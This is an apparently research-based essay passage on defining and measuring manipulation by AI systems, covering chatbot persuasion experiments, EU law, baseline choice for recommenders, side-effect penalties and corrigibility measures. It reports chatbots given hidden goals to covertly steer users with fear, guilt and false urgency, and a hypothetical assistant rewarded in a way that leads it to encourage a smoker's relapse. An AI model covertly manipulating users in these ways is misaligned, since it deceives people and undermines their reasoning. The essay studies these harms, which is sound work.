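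A model can also change people's beliefs without a motive to persuade them. In one version of the experiment in *Just the Facts* (2026), the model was not told to persuade but could offer relevant facts and counterarguments. It lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points, roughly as much as a model told to persuade. The effect clearly weakened only when the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. People were apparently responding to the facts, but facts can also mislead. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Manipulation* (2025), gives the example of a campaign advertisement that quotes an opponent accurately but out of context, over terrifying music.

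### What manipulation might do to reasoning

One common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. The clearest example would be a subliminal advertisement that made people buy a drink without thinking about it, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such techniques almost certainly work far less well than people imagine. Taken literally, the idea is too narrow, because someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about what to do and taken the guilt into account. A looser version that counts every non-rational influence as manipulation is too broad. It would include a job applicant who dresses smartly for an interview to make a better impression than one day's clothes can hardly justify, which few people would call manipulative.

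In 1996, the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. On this account, even an accurate video clip could be manipulative if its maker meant it to leave viewers far angrier than the events deserved. A doctor who frightens a patient about a real danger isn't manipulating the patient, because fear suits the situation.

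Emotional blackmail is a counterexample to defining manipulation as causing false beliefs or inappropriate emotions. If a man truthfully tells his sister that he will never speak to her again unless she lends him money, she has no false belief, and her distress is appropriate. Noggle's 2025 theory covers such pressure by also counting acting against one's own better judgment as a mistake. But the sister might reasonably decide that the relationship is worth the money, and then she has made none of these mistakes.

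Supporters of the trickery account also disagree about what makes a mental state faulty. Some, including Noggle in 1996, say the influencer must regard it as faulty. A chatbot that had learned a false rumour and repeated it as true would then not be manipulating anyone. To apply this version, an investigator would have to find out what the chatbot believed, which is about as hard as establishing its intent. Others say the state must be faulty in fact. Designers who adopted that version would have to decide which beliefs are false and which emotions are excessive, and the formal approaches were partly an attempt to avoid such decisions.

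Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning that it affects people in ways they are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Recommender systems fit this account well, because users see the posts but not why the system chose them. The usual counterexample is open nagging. Some philosophers reply that only the intention behind the influence has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone does not hide the intention either.

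Sunstein thinks one can define manipulation before deciding whether it is wrong. In earlier work, he called an influence manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. Frightening pictures on cigarette packets, one of the test cases in his 2025 book, are hard to classify under this definition. They may tell a smoker nothing new and work mainly through fear, yet they are not obviously manipulative. Whether the definition covers them depends on how much reflection is "sufficient". Sunstein doubts that any single definition will cover every case, but an approximate one may be good enough for the legal right against certain kinds of manipulation that the book proposes.

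Michael Klenk's account (2022) is close to Baron's view that manipulators can be reckless about their methods. For Klenk, manipulators influence people without caring whether their method reveals any reasons to those people. This definition may be too broad. A system with no concept of reasons cannot care whether it reveals them, so even its suggestion of a harmless cookery video would count as manipulation.

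Another philosopher, Shlomo Cohen, argued in 2025 that manipulation has no set of necessary and sufficient conditions. On his view, an influence is more or less manipulative depending on how many typical features it has, such as exploiting psychological weaknesses, lacking transparency and having effects that the target doesn't want. An evaluator who accepts this can count typical techniques rather than look for a strict definition. Researchers at Google DeepMind have done something close to this.

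### Counting techniques and counting converts

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. In their view, manipulation always does "process harm", because it doesn't respect the person's ability to decide for themselves. It also does "outcome harm" if it succeeds and the result is bad for the person. They therefore separately measured how often Google's Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques and how often people changed.

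The study had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant gave an opinion on a public policy, divided imaginary money between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented health supplements. About two thirds then discussed the subject with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. In half of these conversations, Gemini had instructions to use manipulative techniques. In the other half, it had the same goal but was instructed only not to deceive or invent misinformation. The remaining participants read information cards that also favoured one side.

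Afterwards, everyone answered again. The table shows how many of the people who started on the opposite side switched to the side that Gemini or the cards favoured.

| Subject | Information cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini with a hidden goal and manipulative instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In public policy and finance, both versions of Gemini clearly persuaded more people than the cards did, but the difference between the two versions could easily be due to chance. Health was the only area where the version with manipulative instructions persuaded noticeably more people than the other version.

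Participants could also act on their opinions. In the policy task, 34 per cent signed a petition after reading the cards, compared with 39 and 40 per cent after the two kinds of conversation. In the finance task, 52 per cent of card readers staked a small bonus on their chosen investment, compared with 60 and 62 per cent in the two groups that talked to Gemini. The conversations had no clear effect on behaviour in the health task. Results often differed between countries, especially between India and the other two.

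The instructions did change what Gemini wrote. A second language model searched the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. At least one appeared in 30.3 per cent of responses when Gemini had manipulative instructions, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only the goal. Gemini used these techniques over three times as often with the instructions but persuaded about the same number of people. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, though Gemini may have used them more on people who were resisting.

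The two versions of Gemini changed minds on policy at nearly the same rate, although one used much more manipulative methods. This supports measuring methods separately from outcomes. In this experiment, the objection to the extra techniques must therefore rest mostly on disrespect for people's reasoning.

Counting techniques requires recognising them, which proved hard. The judging model was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples, but it matched human raters only 57 per cent of the time on a set with many borderline ones. Experts who labelled a small sample of these harder examples agreed only weakly with the model, at 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with laypeople was slightly worse than chance. One of the eight techniques is exaggerating a danger, and people who disagree about how great the danger is will also disagree about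 whether a warning exaggerates it.

### What the information cards leave out

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health. This ranking depends heavily on the cards used as a baseline. Among participants who were neutral or already leaned the favoured way, Gemini with manipulative instructions moved 49 per cent at least halfway from their first answer to complete certainty in finance, 56 per cent in policy and 59 per cent in health. The cards moved 17, 47 and 58 per cent that far. Gemini's success rate was lowest in finance, but it looks most effective there because the cards moved so few people.

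The health cards quoted reviews from supposed focus groups, and the researchers suggest that people may have found these more convincing than the analysts' views on the finance cards. People may also change their minds about supplements more easily, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

Comparing an AI with cards also misses any effect the two share. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that a conversation with GPT-4o moved political opinions 2.9 points further than a written message from an AI, an increase of 41 per cent. This implies that the message alone moved opinions by about 7 points, and a study that used the message as its baseline would count none of those points as the AI's influence.

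In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour and colleagues compared manipulative chatbots with a neutral one. They assigned 233 people to a neutral chatbot that tried to benefit them, a manipulative chatbot with a hidden goal, or a manipulative chatbot that also had a set of psychological tactics. In financial decisions, 36 per cent of people shifted towards harmful options after talking to the neutral chatbot, compared with 62 per cent for the manipulative chatbot and 60 per cent for the one with tactics. In emotional decisions, such as how to handle a conflict, the figures were 13 per cent for the neutral chatbot and about 42 per cent for each manipulative one.

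Explicit tactics again had no noticeable effect beyond that of the hidden goal, although a moderate difference could easily go undetected in groups of fewer than 80 people. Comparison with a neutral agent isolates the effect of the hidden goal better than comparison with cards, because everyone has a conversation. But people's decisions alone don't show whether the manipulative agents undermined their reasoning or gave them one-sided arguments that they then reasoned about normally.

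### Hidden and open persuasion

The hidden-influence account seems easier to test, because researchers can hide an attempt at persuasion from some people and reveal it to others. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran an eight-week experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy), and the open conversation moved it by 0.36 (equivalent to 21 points).

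This is good evidence that covert persuasion of this kind has a small effect. The researchers add that earlier survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of covertness. The covert chatbot argued only when the subject arose naturally, while the open conversation was about persuasion from the start, so the groups probably differed in how much argument they received as well as in whether they knew its purpose.

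The result doesn't show that covert persuasion is less wrong, because manipulation that fails can still be wrong, just as attempted fraud is. Outside an experiment, someone who asked such a chatbot for help with a household budget might get a concealed attempt to change their politics. People in the open conversation changed their views much more, but they knew the purpose of the arguments and could weigh them with that in mind. Under a definition based on the size of the change, the open conversation would be more suspect, whereas under the hidden-influence account only the covert chatbot manipulated anyone. In Akbulut and colleagues' terms, the covert chatbot did process harm and almost no outcome harm.

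Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to the same persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policy issues, and varied only the on-screen notice about the chatbot. With no notice, support for the chatbot's position rose by 12.6 points out of 100. A prominent "AI-generated" label made no real difference (support rose by 13.1 points), probably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal, support rose by only 6.3 points.

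About half of the chatbot's influence therefore depended on people not knowing what it was doing. The notice revealed the goal, the method and the concealment together, so any of these could explain the drop. People who saw the notice also rated their conversation with the same chatbot 0.62 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale. This makes users' complaints a poor way to detect covert manipulation, because the most manipulated users may not realize they were manipulated.

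In *Just the Facts*, by contrast, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. That experiment concerned conspiracy theories rather than policies, which may explain the difference. People may also become more suspicious when told that a chatbot was instructed to hide its goal than when told only that it will try to persuade them.

### Developers' rules and European law

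Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models describes manipulation mainly by its method. It rules out influencing people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. It also addresses hidden influence, treating it as a warning sign if Claude would not be comfortable telling people how it is influencing them. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, put more weight on purpose. It barred the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, and listed psychological manipulation and concealing relevant facts as forms of steering.

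Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans one kind of manipulative AI. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the ban covers a practice only if it meets all of the article's conditions on method, purpose, effect and harm.

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation applies only to systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. This condition concerns the method of influence, so it doesn't cover ordinary argument. The European Commission's guidelines likewise distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy. But the Act doesn't define "manipulative", so courts may have to decide some of the questions that philosophers dispute.

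The technique must also have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, so a recommender that distorts behaviour as a by-product of optimising for clicks meets this condition. The guidelines extend the ban to systems that learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone having intended it, which limits the requirement of intent that the word "purposefully" suggests.

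The distortion must come from appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. This part of the law is closest to the philosophical accounts, and it has some of the same gaps. For example, the man who threatens never to speak to his sister again leaves her fully informed. A chatbot companion that truthfully threatened to end the relationship might fall outside the ban for the same reason, unless a court decided that emotional pressure also impairs an informed decision.

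The ban applies only if the resulting decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Akbulut and colleagues use a much lower threshold, partly because experimenters can't ethically do serious harm to participants. Experiments like theirs therefore can't directly show that a system meets this condition. The covert political chatbot would probably fall outside the ban, since it is hard to argue that a 1-point shift in opinions about an economic policy significantly harmed anyone.

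Finally, the person must make a decision that they would not otherwise have made. No experiment can establish this for a single person. In the DeepMind finance task, 65 of every 100 people changed sides after talking to Gemini with manipulative instructions, but so did 35 of every 100 who read the cards. As many as 35 of those 65 might have changed sides anyway, and the data don't show which ones. The wording also doesn't specify what "otherwise" refers to. It could be a conversation with the same AI without the manipulative techniques, a page of printed information, or no AI at all.

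## What counts as the user without the system

The word "otherwise" in the EU AI Act raises the question of what the person would have been like without the system. This question arises for every method that measures influence by comparison, and a similar one arises for harm. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* cites a definition under which an action harms someone only if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. Applying that definition requires deciding what would have happened instead.

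Suppose a person talks to an AI assistant for a month about a proposed city tax on cars. Their support for the tax, on a scale from 0 to 10, starts at 5 and ends at 6. Without the assistant, they would have discussed the tax with friends who strongly favour it, and reached 8. If the assistant had only supplied random articles, they would have stayed at 5. If they had studied the evidence carefully, they would have reached 6.

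| Baseline | Support for the tax | Apparent effect of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The user's starting opinion | 5 | Raised support by 1 |
| Random articles | 5 | Raised support by 1 |
| No assistant | 8 | Lowered support by 2 |
| Informed reflection | 6 | None |

Using the same facts, one critic could accuse the assistant of pushing the user towards the tax, another could accuse it of holding the user back, and the company could reply that the assistant did neither.

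The choice of baseline matters even more if the company trains the assistant to keep the user's opinion close to it. The assistant would learn to keep the user at 5, working against the friends, if the baseline is the starting opinion, but it would learn to bring the user to 8, persuading the user in the friends' place, if the baseline is "no assistant".

### What each baseline takes for granted

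A designer who compares users' current opinions with their starting ones treats every change as suspect, including changes that come from reading the news. This baseline also gives special authority to whatever users happened to think on the day they signed up.

Random content allows for change, but the result depends on the mix of available content. If 80 per cent of the articles in a collection favour the car tax, a random selection will mostly favour it too. An assistant that gave both sides equal space could then appear to turn people against the tax. Random content can also be a poor stand-in for Carroll and colleagues' "omniscient" user. In the car tax example, random articles give 5 and careful study gives 6, so the judgement of whether the assistant did anything wrong depends on which is used as the baseline.

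A chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows, has the advantage that real people use it. A designer who uses it as the baseline accepts the user's choice of accounts and gives an account that posts forty times a day forty times as much space as one that posts once.

Comparing one company's system with a competitor's can show that the system is unusual, but not that the whole industry has a problem. If two assistants both pushed people towards the tax, each would look harmless compared with the other.

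If the baseline is no product, everything else in the person's life counts as acceptable influence, including friends, television and salespeople. The designer also has to guess how the person would otherwise have spent the time they spend on the product. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* points out that researchers face much the same choices when they ask whether recommenders "amplify" certain posts, since a post is only amplified relative to some other way of distributing it.

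### Whether the baseline hides a value judgment

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* argues that methods based on "natural" change still require deciding which changes are harmful, but that the decision is "hidden behind some of the design choices". This is partly self-criticism, since Micah Carroll was a lead author of both this paper and the earlier one that proposed natural preference shifts. The paper's example is users who would become more left-wing, more right-wing or more polarised without the system. A recommender that kept such users moderate would be further from the baseline than one that polarised them as much as they would have been without it.

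The best defence is that a baseline only picks out cases for someone to review, as Carroll and colleagues proposed. In the car tax example, a reviewer could see the 1-point rise over random articles, read the conversations, find that the assistant had presented good evidence fairly, and approve it.

This defence deals well with false alarms but poorly with missed cases. If random content would also have made people more extreme, a recommender that did the same would raise no alarm, and nobody would review it. Reviewers also need a standard for judging the cases that are flagged, so review still requires a value judgment, though it makes that judgment easier to see and challenge.

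Using several baselines doesn't avoid the problem either. If a departure from any one baseline triggers a review, the assistant in the example needs one. If a review requires departures from all four, the assistant passes, because it matches informed reflection. Averaging the four effects (+1, +1, −2 and 0) gives zero, even though three of them are nonzero.

### Preferences that were never free of influence

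Philosophers questioned whether unassisted preferences deserve special respect long before recommender systems existed. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses the fable of a fox that decides some grapes are sour because it cannot reach them. The fox has an adaptive preference, meaning one that forms because the alternative is out of reach. Similarly, the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that people long deprived by poverty or discrimination may stop wanting what they have no hope of getting, so satisfying their wants is a poor measure of how well their lives are going.

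Suppose a woman grew up in a town where nobody expected girls to go to university, and she has never wanted to go. An assistant tells her about scholarships, and she applies for one. Her preferences are now very different from what they would have been without the assistant. But someone who thinks her original preference was adaptive, meaning that it formed to fit what her town expected of girls, would say the assistant corrected a distortion.

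In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, users drift towards tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy. They adapt in a similar way even when recommendations are random, so their "natural" preferences are partly a response to what a random feed makes convenient.

The idea of adaptive preferences does not supply a better baseline, though. Elster distinguished the fox's unwitting change from deliberately trying to want what one can have, which can be sensible. A runner who injures a knee and comes to love swimming has adapted, but few people would call the new preference distorted. A company could also abuse the idea to justify almost any change to its users by calling their previous preferences adaptive.

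### Lessons from research on side effects

Researchers who try to stop AI systems from damaging their surroundings face the same problem of choosing a baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, describes bad incentives that a poor choice can create.

One is interference. A robot that must keep a kitchen as it found it has an incentive to stop people from cooking there. Similarly, an assistant that must keep its user's support for the car tax at 5 has an incentive to stop the user's friends from changing the user's mind.

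Comparing the world with how it would have turned out if the system had never acted can create an incentive for offsetting, in which the system undoes its own good work. Suppose an assistant gets a reward for helping a smoker quit and a penalty for any difference from what would have happened without it. Without the assistant, the person would still be smoking, so once it has its reward, it can reduce the penalty by encouraging the person to start again.

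A third option, the stepwise inaction baseline, avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on. After the smoker has quit, doing nothing leaves them a non-smoker, so the assistant gains nothing from a relapse. But past influence becomes part of the starting point, as it does in forecasts for a recommender's existing users, so the designer has to catch a lie when the assistant tells it.

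Doing nothing can also be harmful, and the system is then not penalized for side effects that its inaction would have caused anyway. If the software driving a car does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes, so the software is not penalized for any damage that the crash would also have done. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better baseline, but say such a baseline is hard to define without reference to the particular task. Similarly, if a chatbot companion suddenly stopped replying to a lonely user, the user might be badly hurt, and a mildly cruel reply could look harmless by comparison.

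### Harms and Byrnes on doing nothing

In 2024, the AI safety researcher Max Harms tried to define corrigibility using an inaction policy, one that always does nothing. A corrigible AI is, roughly, one that leaves people able to direct and correct it. Harms's measure multiplies how much the AI empowers a person by the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the person's values and what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. If an AI's help scored 10 for empowerment but reduced the similarity to 0.6, its overall score would be 6.

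Harms did not know how to separate good counsel from manipulation, so this measure penalises both. He presented it as a stopgap and acknowledged that it would discourage an AI from talking even about the history of philosophy.

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) thought that Harms had understated how bad the stopgap was. Byrnes doubts that manipulation has any precise definition, and he pointed out that even plain, true facts can change what a person wants. By this argument, an AI that was not allowed to change what people want could hardly tell them anything.

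Harms replied in the comments that the rule should protect what a person ultimately cares about and leave their plans open to change. For example, the AI could tell him that a store was closed, which would change his plan to go there. But it should not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. He added that he worries about an AI that warps his values by telling him a series of facts. Byrnes then edited the post to say that the objection might be an overstatement. Byrnes still thought the distinction between plans and values was too abstract to build into the kind of AI he works on.

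Harms's reply allows ordinary factual help, but it requires separating plans from values. Someone who already wants cleaner air might support the car tax after learning that it would reduce pollution, which would change only their plan. Someone else might support it because they had come to care more about cyclists. Both could move from 5 to 6, and we couldn't tell from the number which kind of change had occurred. The stories about pigs might also be true, and a person might later be glad to have heard them.

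The rule also protects whatever would have happened without the AI. Harms allowed an exception for the stories about pigs if the AI needed them to counteract some other pressure and keep him closer to the values he would have had if the AI had done nothing. But if a propagandist would have changed someone's values without the AI's intervention, the rule would penalize the AI for preventing it, even if the person had asked for protection.

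Harms accepted this criticism and suggested imagining that the AI does nothing for only a short time, such as a minute. Hardly anyone's values change in a minute, so the AI could now protect the person from the propagandist. But the baseline is then almost the same as the person's present values, so any change in those values becomes suspect again.

### What the person would conclude in the end

Byrnes also considers comparing people's views with the conclusions they would reach on their own with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. An AI would be giving counsel if it pushed someone towards those conclusions, and manipulating them if it pushed them away. In the car tax example, the assistant would have given good counsel, because the user ended up at 6. This baseline is appealing because it allows people to learn and does not assume that friends or random articles are a good influence.

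Byrnes raises several doubts about it. Unlimited reflection may have no definite result, and a real person with infinite time might go mad. It is unclear how many people would reach true beliefs, or whether others would be happy with the conclusions. An AI that served someone's eventual conclusions might also refuse correction from the person as they are now.

The result could also depend on the order in which the person sees the evidence. A commenter on Byrnes's post imagines a list of experiences that change how much someone cares about cats compared with dogs, where each experience has half as much effect as the one before. If the first moves the person by half a point, the next by a quarter and so on, the total shift can approach 1 point in either direction. In the car tax example, a user who starts at 5 could finish anywhere between 4 and 6. An AI that chose the order could bring them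 close to either end without leaving anything out for long, so "After informed reflection, 6" would be only one of many possible results.

Nobody can observe ideal reflection, but researchers can observe modest versions of it, such as the deliberative polls in *DeliberationBench*. The polls' organisers still have to choose the briefing materials and decide what counts as balanced.

### Switching real feeds on and off

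The chronological feed is the easiest of these baselines to test on a real platform, because researchers can assign people to it. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the default feeds to chronological ones for three months during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet their political attitudes, including polarisation, did not change significantly.

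The changes in content show that a chronological feed is not neutral. On these platforms, a designer who used it as the baseline would be treating a larger share of untrustworthy content as normal.

The lack of change in attitudes could mean that the algorithms had little effect in the first place, or that three months without them is too short to undo years of use. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both turning the algorithm on and turning it off. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X to either its algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76 per cent had been using the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent the chronological one, so some people in each group changed feeds and others did not.

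The table shows the effect of each change in standard deviations, compared with people who stayed on their original feed.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on made people's views on policy and current events more conservative. For example, 25 per cent of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no clear effect on political views. The group that began on the algorithmic feed was about three times as large as the other, so a small sample does not explain the lack of a clear effect.

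The same algorithm, compared with the same baseline, therefore appears to have changed opinions in one group but not in the other. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because of the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more conservative content and more political activists, and people who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. The researchers found that a chronological feed for these people would have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. A chronological feed can therefore still show the effects of an algorithm that the user has stopped using.

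This is good evidence that removing a system is different from never having had it, but it doesn't directly show that the change was permanent, because the researchers never turned the system on for anyone and then off again. The two groups had also chosen different feeds before the experiment, and may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure, such as how much control they like. The results concern one platform in 2023 and seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents.

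Other experiments keep the platform's own ranking as the baseline and test alternatives to it. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a 10-day experiment with 1,256 users of X that used a language model to rerank posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes. The reranking changed affective polarisation, the difference between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one, by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

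Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US election. A browser extension gave each person either the ordinary feed or one of five alternatives, which made changes such as promoting constructive posts or adding reliable news. Over six months, the alternatives together reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the difference in warmth by about 1.5 degrees. The effect is small, though they note that the difference has grown by only about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades. Time spent on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly, while time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day. People took the final survey while the new feeds were still running, so it could not show whether the effect would last after they returned to the old ones.

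Stray and colleagues describe their result as a reduction in polarisation because they use the platforms' ordinary feeds as the baseline. Someone who thought platforms should promote constructive posts could use the same figures to say that the ordinary feeds increase polarisation. The measured difference between the two feeds doesn't determine which one is the intervention.

### Changing the feed for everyone

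These experiments changed only some users' feeds. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues point out that a ranking algorithm may also change what people choose to post. In that case, someone on a chronological feed would still be reading posts that other people had written to rank well under the algorithm. When Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users about individual posts, those that the engagement-based algorithm had selected tended to leave readers feeling better about their own political side and worse about the other than chronological posts did. It is unclear whether those feelings last.

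*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) uses a simulation to estimate what would happen if a whole population changed feeds. It fits a model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. For each month, the model predicts which posts each user sees, then which of those they retweet. When everyone in the simulation had a chronological feed, users spread their attention over more accounts and the audiences of different accounts overlapped more, in every month simulated. Engagement fell modestly.

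An experiment on individual attitudes could easily miss such an effect. But Pisani and colleagues used posts that politicians and news outlets had published, so their simulated chronological feed still contained whatever the old algorithm had encouraged those accounts to write. They also measured retweets, which are weak evidence of what people think.

### When almost everyone uses AI

When researchers can't assign people to a system at random, they often compare its users with similar people who don't use it. *Algorithmic Cultivation* (2026) does this to study whether a person's first use of an algorithmic feed changes how they write. The paper acknowledges that it lacks a "true counterfactual", since nobody can observe the same person both with and without the feed. So it matches users with people who had similar characteristics beforehand but never used the feed.

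This works as long as there are plenty of non-users who resemble the users. If nearly everyone uses AI, the few who don't will probably be unusual. They may distrust the technology or be unable to afford it, and their opinions may differ for those reasons. Researchers could instead pay some users to give up AI for a while, but the X experiment suggests that people who have stopped using a system can differ from people who never started.

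Non-users would also live among users. In the car tax example, the user would have reached 8 without the assistant because of friends who strongly favoured the tax. Suppose those friends use the same assistant, and it has moved them from 8 to 6. A person who avoids the assistant but talks to these friends might also end up at 6. Comparing the user with this non-user would then show no effect, although the assistant had lowered everyone's support by 2. Such a comparison becomes less able to detect an influence as more people share it.

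A world without any AI would avoid this problem, but no experiment can create one, and records from before AI became common also reflect many other differences from the present. A company also usually has to choose between versions of its product rather than decide whether AI should exist, and it can randomly assign people to those versions.

Comparing versions of a system is practical, but it misses any influence the versions share. In *The AI's Poker Face*, a model moved opinions without instructions to take a side. If everyone already talked to that model every day, researchers would probably use it as the baseline and record its influence as zero.

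## Whether removing incentives is enough, and what it costs

If a system gains nothing from changing people, the choice of baseline matters less. But removing the incentive protects people only if a system without it is unlikely to harm them. Removing it could also make some useful systems less effective, such as tutors, which are meant to change people.

### Harm as a side effect

Suppose a company freezes a model of a user's original opinions and scores its recommender on the clicks this model predicts. For a user with a mild interest in immigration, the model predicts clicks on 60 per cent of angry speeches, 50 per cent of news reports and 40 per cent of cookery videos. The recommender therefore shows the speeches, and the user gradually becomes more extreme.

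The recommender has no instrumental control incentive over the user's opinions, because its score would be the same if they never changed. The simple test for intent also detects none, because the recommender would show the speeches even to someone who was going to become extreme anyway. Yet a recommender built to radicalise this user might show the same videos.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their example is a user who is most interested in the content that would radicalise them. They suggest analysing such cases with an idea from Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), which argues that a system can systematically push a variable because that variable is correlated with the score, even when changing it is not a means to a higher score.

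Armstrong and Gorman's example is a mobile game that matches new players against stronger opponents who carry an expensive weapon. The new player loses, decides that the weapon made the difference, and buys it. To stop this, the company could score the matchmaker on what players would have bought if their ranking of the weapons had not changed.

This works if the expensive weapon is just a flashier sword, because players learn the same skills from the fight whichever sword the opponent carries. But suppose it is a mace, no better than the sword but used differently. Players who lose to a mace learn something about fighting with one, and they also come to overrate it. The matchmaker now has to predict what someone would buy if they had learned about maces but kept their original ranking, and its data contain no such person. Two explanations of past purchases fit the data equally well:

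| Player | In the data? | Buys, if ranking decides | Buys, if skill decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the sword, original ranking | Yes | Sword | Sword |
| Learned the mace, overrates it | Yes | Mace | Mace |
| Learned the mace, original ranking | No | Sword | Mace |

If the matchmaker learns the second explanation, it will keep promoting the mace as if the company had changed nothing. More data might include a few players of the missing kind, but they would probably be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The matchmaker might then choose everyone's opponents based on what this artist did.

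In the comments, a member of the team that proposed the fix agreed that a system can influence a variable it has no incentive to control. The team had added the word "instrumental" to the name of the incentive to make this clearer. Armstrong replied that the danger was greater than that of ordinary side effects, because the system could learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

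The fix does help in some cases. Another commenter describes a recommender that shows five posts in a row to a user who leaves at the first one they don't click. The user has a 50 per cent chance of clicking on each cat post. They have only a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a first panda post, but if they do, they become a panda enthusiast and click on all the rest. Five panda posts get 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts get about 0.97. If the recommender's estimate leaves out the change in the user, the figure for pandas is only about 0.66, so it shows cats. But if every available post changed people's opinions, no way of choosing among them would prevent the change.

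A designer could also hold more variables fixed, such as the player's knowledge of the game. The same commenter points out that each added constraint makes the matchmaker worse at increasing sales, and that picking opponents at random would get the same result more simply.

These cases make the stability requirement harder to meet than it seems. A puzzle box may survive random fumbling, but a recommender's side effects are not random. It always picks the most interesting video, so if interesting videos also tend to radicalise people, the effects add up. To test whether people's opinions are stable, researchers would have to expose those people to a system that pursues its permitted goal well. Random content could make the opinions look more stable than they are, as it would have in the news simulation.

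Farquhar and colleagues thought that competing influences might keep political beliefs stable. This is also less reassuring if many recommenders independently identify the same kind of content as the most interesting, because the influences would no longer compete.

Widening the definition of intent to include foreseen side effects would not reliably solve the problem either. Ashton's oblique intent requires the system to be almost certain that the effect will follow, and a recommender scored on frozen opinions does not need to predict how users' actual opinions will change.

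Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use a broader definition of incentive that includes side effects. They model a person whose standard of evaluation can change. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best by that objective makes the person's standard develop differently from how it would have if the system had done nothing. Under this definition, the recommender with the angry speeches has an incentive to influence the user, although it gains nothing from the user's new opinions. Even a system rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible would have this incentive if random behaviour changed people's standards.

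This more cautious definition covers the harm that the narrower one misses, but it also covers harmless side effects and depends on what counts as doing nothing.

### How far ahead the system plans

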